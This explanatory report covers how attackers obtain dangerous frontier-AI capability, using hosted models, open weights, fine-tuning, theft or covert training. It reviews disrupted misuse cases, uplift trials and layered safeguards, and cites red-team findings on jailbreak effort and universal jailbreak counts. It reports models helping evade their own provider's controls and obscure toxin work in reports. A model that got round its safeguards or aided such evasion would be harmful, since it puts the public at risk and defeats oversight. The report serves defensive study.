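# Open deployment and covert training as routes to the misuse of frontier AI

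## How a would-be attacker can obtain a dangerous AI capability

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI programs currently in existence, able to write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Some of the skills that make them useful to a virologist or a network engineer would also help someone who wanted to make a weapon or break into a network. Such a person has two broad ways of getting that help. In open deployment, a company lets outsiders use a model it has built, so the attacker only has to use it for harm. In covert training, the attacker trains a model, or substantially retrains one, and hides this from the authorities or the public. In several mixed cases, the attacker takes a model that somebody else built and trains it further in private.

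### How developers build and release a model

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as a process in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows and needs less computing power. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, which developers use both to sharpen skills and to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. In a related method called distillation, the developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that a cheaper "student" gains some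 of the abilities of an expensive "teacher".

Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. One of the main inputs is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training requires chips and data centres, and a government can try to control AI development through them, an approach called compute governance. One of its tools is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply.

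A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use. If it is hosted, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). If it is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale, from most to least restricted: apps, APIs, APIs that also let customers fine-tune the model, downloadable weights, and weights published with data and code.

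Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important dividing line at the point where the weights become downloadable. Until then, the provider can update a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Once people can download the weights, the provider loses these controls, and nobody can recall the copies. The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards, such as the trained habit of refusing, are in the weights. Others, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, are separate programs that a person running the model on their own machine can leave out. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, is less than a year on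 recent estimates.

### Misuse and uplift

Misuse means using a model to cause harm on purpose. Uplift is the usual term for how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with other available tools. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and withholding it from a similar group. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks with either several frontier models or ordinary internet search. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. This result doesn't show how much the models would help the same people with laboratory work.

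The size of any uplift also depends on the baseline used to measure it. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Other analysts prefer "marginal risk", the amount that a release adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

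### Five routes, from the least demanding to the most

1. The attacker uses a hosted model. This takes an account and some way past the safeguards, for example a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable way of prompting that gets a model to answer most requests it should refuse. The provider can log the requests, notice a pattern and ban the user.
2. The attacker runs an open-weight model. The files are free to download, but a large model needs a powerful computer, which the attacker must own or rent. The developer sees nothing of the use, and a company that rents out the machine is the only outsider well placed to notice.
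3. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model. On top of the hardware this calls for suitable data and some engineering skill. Again a cloud company might notice, and on privately owned chips probably nobody would.
4. The attacker copies or steals a closed model. Copying by distillation takes a large number of answers from the hosted model, and the provider may spot the traffic. Stealing the weights takes skilled hackers or a helper on the inside, and the people with the best chance of noticing are the developer's own security staff.
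5. The attacker trains a model from scratch. For a leading general-purpose model this means a large stock of chips, huge amounts of data, specialist staff and a very large budget. Chip sellers, data-centre operators, cloud companies and governments could all notice.

An attacker's options range from using a hosted model, the pure form of open deployment, to secretly training one from scratch, the pure form of covert training. Every option in between starts with a model someone else built. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, explicitly assumes an attacker who lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model of that level but can do substantial further training on a finished one. That training may remove the model's refusals, or it may go further and improve the model's skill in a dangerous field such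 as biology or hacking. Training to improve dangerous skills already counts as covert training if it is large-scale and secret, even though OpenAI did the expensive initial training and gave the model away.

<br>

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes how an attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can send prompts can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining the model requires at least an API that allows fine-tuning, and intervening on its internal workings requires the weights. Someone with stolen weights is therefore effectively in the designer's position, and the paper places users of a leaked or openly released model close to that position.

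*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same overlap to argue against restricting open-weight models. It cites a 2024 demonstration in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards from both Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts. On this view, a ban on open weights would block one path but leave the underlying weakness in place, because most commercial providers also sell fine-tuning. The technical point is sound, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it. Nobody can oversee a model on a private machine in this way.

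Training from scratch can mean building a rival to the leading general-purpose models, or it can mean training or retraining a dedicated model for one harmful or military purpose, which may be much narrower. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what a narrow system can do. Researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such systems from their definition of frontier AI. They think that existing law should already cover anyone who builds one on purpose, and that lawmakers should urgently amend it where it does not.

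### Who the attackers are and what limits them

AI companies' safety policies are vague about the attacker. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Magic, a small coding-model company, was unusually exact, describing a cyberattacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of the kind, although they are the ones who cannot take back a release. Zhang proposes describing any attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

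Individuals are short of most of these, but whether that keeps them harmless is disputed. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree most about lone attackers. The case for doubting that they could succeed rests largely on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions fail to convey. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the need for it is not a dependable barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single case from chemistry cannot settle how hard biology is for a beginner, but it is evidence that a lack of training does not guarantee failure.

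Terrorist groups can divide the work and may have more money, but they still need scientific skill, materials and somewhere to work. Meta's policy, as quoted by METR, covers the risk that a model could enable small cells of low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory procedures. Criminal groups are better equipped for digital work. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Zhang summarises, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues rank would-be thieves of weights in five tiers. From lowest to highest, these are amateurs; lone professionals with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000; cybercrime syndicates; leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations; and the same institutions in their top-priority operations. A syndicate might therefore steal a model that it could not afford to train.

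States have the most options. A rich state can use deployed models, steal weights or pay for its own training. Its limits are access to chips and specialist staff and, if it wants secrecy, the difficulty of hiding a large project. A poorer state may still gain from a deployed model. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already publicly available, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

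Insiders at a developer already have access that other actors have to work for. Nevo and colleagues put them in the same tier as cybercrime syndicates. Internal permissions and monitoring limit what an insider can take, and stolen weights are of little use without hardware to run them. Know-how is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that some training methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which would help someone training their own model. Insiders can also access a model before outside users can.

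The routes open to an attacker depend on their resources. Google DeepMind argues in its policy, in a passage that Zhang quotes, that the people who would gain the most help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights as a cybercrime syndicate could. If that is right, the weakest attackers depend on whatever developers choose to deploy, and secret training is mainly an option for states and a few very well-funded organisations. The exception is a narrow, dedicated model, which may not need a frontier budget.

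### Where the distinction comes from

When Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access*, AI researchers were mostly debating which code and models to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane pointed out that people can copy a model as a file, but they can also use it remotely without having the file. He argued that withholding part of the information works badly because no partial disclosure allows only good uses. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

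He proposed instead that the developer keep the model in the cloud and let users interact with it only in controlled ways, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. He divided the controls into use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building their own version to escape the use controls. An attacker who jailbreaks a hosted model defeats the use controls, while one who fine-tunes, steals or rebuilds a model avoids them altogether.

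A year later, Anderljung and colleagues brought a similar distinction into the debate on regulation. Their "Deployment Safety Problem" is the difficulty of preventing a deployed model from causing harm while users keep finding new ways past its safeguards. Their "Proliferation Problem" is the spread of the capability itself, through open release, theft or reproduction by another developer. They added that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may not discover that a model needed to be contained until others have copied it.

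The economics behind their argument still hold. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to use, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to make one. The cost of creating one has since risen to hundreds of millions. Their examples of proliferation, some of them harmless, show that capabilities can spread at very different speeds, though they did not claim the examples were typical. An open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about two years. The weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, were on public websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT. The resulting model, Alpaca, relied on both Meta's weights and OpenAI's hosted service, so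 it belongs to two of the middle routes.

Companies have since built the same division into their safety policies. In December 2025, METR found measures against misuse of deployed models in all twelve policies it surveyed, and measures to protect model weights from theft in eleven. These policies cover each company's own models, so they don't stop an attacker who trains one independently.

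## Misuse of hosted models: how it works and what has been caught

Everything a person asks of a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider has a chance to notice misuse, stop it and publish what it found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of accounts that the company had disrupted since it began reporting publicly in February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents a longer and more recent set of cases, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The users worked with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards.

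### From a new account to a ban

An attacker first has to get access. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some countries, and many of the people it caught were in one of them. Some hid their location behind a VPN or a rented server. Others bought access from resellers, who run large numbers of accounts under false identities, or used an API key stolen from a legitimate customer. The provider can first notice something suspicious at this stage, because it can see the user's email address, payment card and network. Anthropic linked one biology account to a group of accounts it had already banned, because their operators logged in through the same proxies. A stolen key is harder to spot, since the traffic seems to come from a paying customer. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

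The next opportunity to stop misuse comes when the user sends requests. The model may refuse, and separate classifiers may block the exchange and flag it for a human investigator. Attackers respond by disguising the purpose of the work or spreading it over many sessions. Nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer failed, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently once the developer broke the job into smaller pieces. Some frauds can't be detected from a single conversation. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception and payments took place outside the chat.

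To catch this sort of misuse, the provider has to compare sessions and accounts, which it can do only if it has kept the records. Some business customers use a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not store what they send. Leads can also come from outside the provider, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. Anthropic's investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and share the findings with governments and other companies when relevant.

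One case from May 2026 went through all of these stages. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Chikungunya is carried by mosquitoes, can cause weeks or months of severe pain, and has no licensed treatment. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. This mismatch worried Anthropic enough to keep investigating, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

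The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service, so Anthropic could not see the content. Its developers obtained more accounts from grey-market resellers. They had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

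Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again on consumer subscriptions under new identities, and had changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. An automated test for the new version failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had presented the task as a way of dealing with excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. All this work went on even though the classifier had worked as intended on the original request and Anthropic's investigation had uncovered the whole platform.

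### The biological cases

Anthropic describes four other biological cases. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan involved introducing mutations linked to airborne spread, and judging by the data, the group probably had the virus in its laboratory. Classifiers on the stronger models kept the researcher on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that the help these two models gave was mostly clerical.

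A different reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone trying to preserve or strengthen the virus.

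The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a program for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another used a computer to redesign toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in the quarterly progress reports. Anthropic's classifier mostly did not interfere with either researcher because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

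It is not known whether any of these people meant harm. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody. They may not even know of such a plan. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that their work was basic or defensive science. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, countries and institutions and the exact agents they worked on, so no independent virologist can examine the experiments and say how dangerous they were.

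In the same investigation, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for harm. The figure therefore measures how much research these institutions were doing with a model they were not supposed to have, not how many weapons projects they were running. Anthropic takes its cases as evidence that researchers linked to these states routinely get round its access controls, but not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

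### Hacking, weapons and propaganda

Intent is much clearer in hacking cases, and models have taken over more of the work. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group directed Claude against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work and that a human stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. It identified the accounts with the most privileges, created backdoors, extracted data and documented the stolen credentials for use in the next stage.

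That percentage measures how the group divided its labour, not how much worse the group would have done without Claude, since a state can also hire more hackers or use another model. The speed is better evidence that Claude made a difference, because no human team could have matched it.

According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working by September 2026. One was a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Microsoft's own report in July on one of the methods involved gives this case some outside support. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who were after money, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours in one intrusion. In another, their AI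 agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

Google has seen a similar change. According to CyberInsider, the company's report for the third quarter of 2026 drew on activity detected on its own platforms, its tracking of attackers and investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a breach. In one intrusion, a financially motivated attacker took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used a set of cooperating AI agents to build and launch a mass credential theft in under six hours. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

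Of Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing guidance code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the cell, it had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. According to Anthropic, the people who used Claude to develop weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware, so they mainly gained software labour.

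OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve propaganda and fraud. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had banned one Russian and one Iranian group of accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises the findings. The Russian group ran a false think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented names. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to produce campaign material, so it is hard to say how much of the operation's success was due to AI.

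Other campaigns have had little effect. An earlier Russian operation, which promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel, seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's February cases, reports that the models helped with drafting and translation, while a campaign's reach depended on the accounts and websites its operators already had. Internal messages from a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men mentioned thousands of dollars a day in revenue, which OpenAI could not verify.

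### What the case counts leave out

These cases don't establish that hosted models are the main tool of people who misuse AI. They are subject to a selection effect, because a provider can only count misuse that passes through its own servers. Someone who misuses an open-weight model on a private computer adds nothing to any provider's total, so the providers' case lists can't be used to estimate how many such users there are.

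Hosted misuse is also only partly visible. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught half of all such accounts, the true number would be about 1,700. If it caught one in twenty, the number would be over 16,000. Because the detection rate is unknown, a rise in bans from one year to the next could mean more misuse, more customers or better detection.

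The people who get caught probably differ from those who don't. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, and that more capable users make their requests look harmless. Anthropic also selects which cases to publish. It chose its September cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse.

Some cases partly show what happens on other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, and gives the example of a Chinese influence operator. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that this person was linked to Chinese law enforcement and wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, but the user later returned for help polishing status reports on it,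 and OpenAI learned of an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The effort also used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Similarly, a China-based developer of software for suppressing air defences ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. In both cases the provider found out about the other models only because the user needed the provider's model too, so it would never have noticed an operator who was content with an open-weight model.

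In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, a malicious service sold underground as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial APIs. If other such services work the same way, some apparent use of private criminal models is really misuse of hosted models.

Investigations of breaches are a useful check on the providers' logs, because they begin with a victim and can uncover an attack whichever model was used. But they only cover attacks that somebody noticed, and the traces may not identify the model. They also cannot uncover a weapons project that has not yet hurt anyone. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that we can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. That may well be right, but it is a working assumption and does not show how much misuse comes through each route.

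### How much access to a model adds

Even a complete list of cases would show only that people used a model, not how much it helped them. Anthropic tries to judge this uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but investigators have no control group of similar attackers working without the model.

The best direct evidence on hands-on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory, working on tasks that together resemble making a virus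 from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The virus they were asked to produce was a harmless one used in research.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. They did worse at assembling DNA, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single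 model.

Because so few people finished, the main result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an analysis after the fact that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with a model as without. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The results for partial progress are somewhat more favourable to the models. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group got that far.

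This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on novices in the summer of 2025, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models ran without safety classifiers, so members of the public using the same hosted models might have received less help than the participants did. However, the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Better-trained users might have benefited more.

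The result is compatible with the much larger gain that Scale AI and its partners found on knowledge tasks, since a model can help a novice more with answering questions than with keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often can't. If so, their trial probably understates how much models could help the people in Anthropic's biological cases, who were all working scientists.

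The models have also changed since the trial. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants only got access to GPT-5 in August 2025, more than halfway through the eight weeks. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

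## Controls on hosted models: refusals, monitoring and restricted access

The better-protected hosted models have several layers of safeguards, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls "defense in depth". These include checks on new accounts, refusals, classifiers, account reviews and suspension. For models with the strongest hacking skills, providers also limit the full capability to approved users.

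### Identity and region checks

Checking a new user's email address, payment card and location keeps out people who won't put much effort into evading the checks, and it gives investigators records to examine if the account later looks suspicious. The main drawback is that honest people in unsupported countries lose access.

The checks fail against anyone who buys access from a reseller or uses a stolen key, as many of the people in Anthropic's cases did. Later controls that depend on knowing who the user is have the same weakness. For example, a provider can't learn much from an account's history if the attacker opens a new account every week.

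### Refusal training

Refusals stop many people who simply ask for something harmful, and they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model because the behavior is trained into its weights. But the model has to infer the purpose of a request from the conversation, and an attacker can word the request to hide that purpose.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is the first model that the company rates "Critical" for hacking, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

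Comparisons of this kind tend to overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models do badly. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had kept out of that training.

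Even a 91.5% refusal rate can still give an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but OpenAI's harder test also accounts for repeated attempts. An attacking program adjusts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attacks. Both kinds of test cover the model alone, without the classifiers normally used with it.

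Some developers' refusal training offers very little protection. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every field tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4-Pro without changes.

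Training a model to refuse more requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. OpenAI says Astra does this less often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" can cut off an exchange that looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

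*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the system harder to defeat while using less computation. The classifier now judges the answer together with the request while the model is still writing, because an answer may look harmless without the question. Checking everything this way with a large classifier took a lot of computation, so the researchers added a first check called a "probe", a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it works. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic for the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

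The researchers compared four versions. They paid people to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test prompts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
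| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost figures cover only the classifiers. If the previous generation still added roughly 23.7% to running costs, the latest version would add a little under 1%. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, the latest version recorded which requests it would have refused, and these came to one in 2,000, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

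The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. People asking for recipes will almost never trigger a classifier for biological weapons, while a virologist might do so regularly. In the researchers' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

The latest version did best on security, but the evidence is limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in the version with two external classifiers, but experts outside the programme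 later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A successful attack can still leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the previous generation. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

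Classifiers also cover only the subjects their developers choose, and they can't establish how someone will use an answer. Several of the biological projects Anthropic investigated got through because their stated aims were medical or protective.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

No layer is perfect, so testers measure how much work it takes to get past the whole system. The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks models with the developers' cooperation, so that the developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but the team had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

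In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Protection also depended heavily on the subject. Jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

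AISI's 2026 results show that safeguards against malicious hacking can still be broken within a working day. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every testing round up to launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had more access than ordinary customers.

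FAR.AI has compared providers using the same attacks on each. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on five areas of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area. An automated random search tried 1,000 combinations of known techniques, and experts then put together another 500.

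The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts' combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by random search would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for the other two models, if they have a jailbreak of this kind. These estimates cover only the search with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices for a working jailbreak.

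FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them for both. The difference probably comes from the methods, though OpenAI had also changed its safeguards in the meantime. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, whereas AISI's experts can keep working on one target and have better access to it. FAR.AI's test is therefore good at identifying weakly protected models, but a determined expert may still be able to jailbreak a model that passes.

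Progress can also be uneven within one company. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many for the newer model as for the older one.

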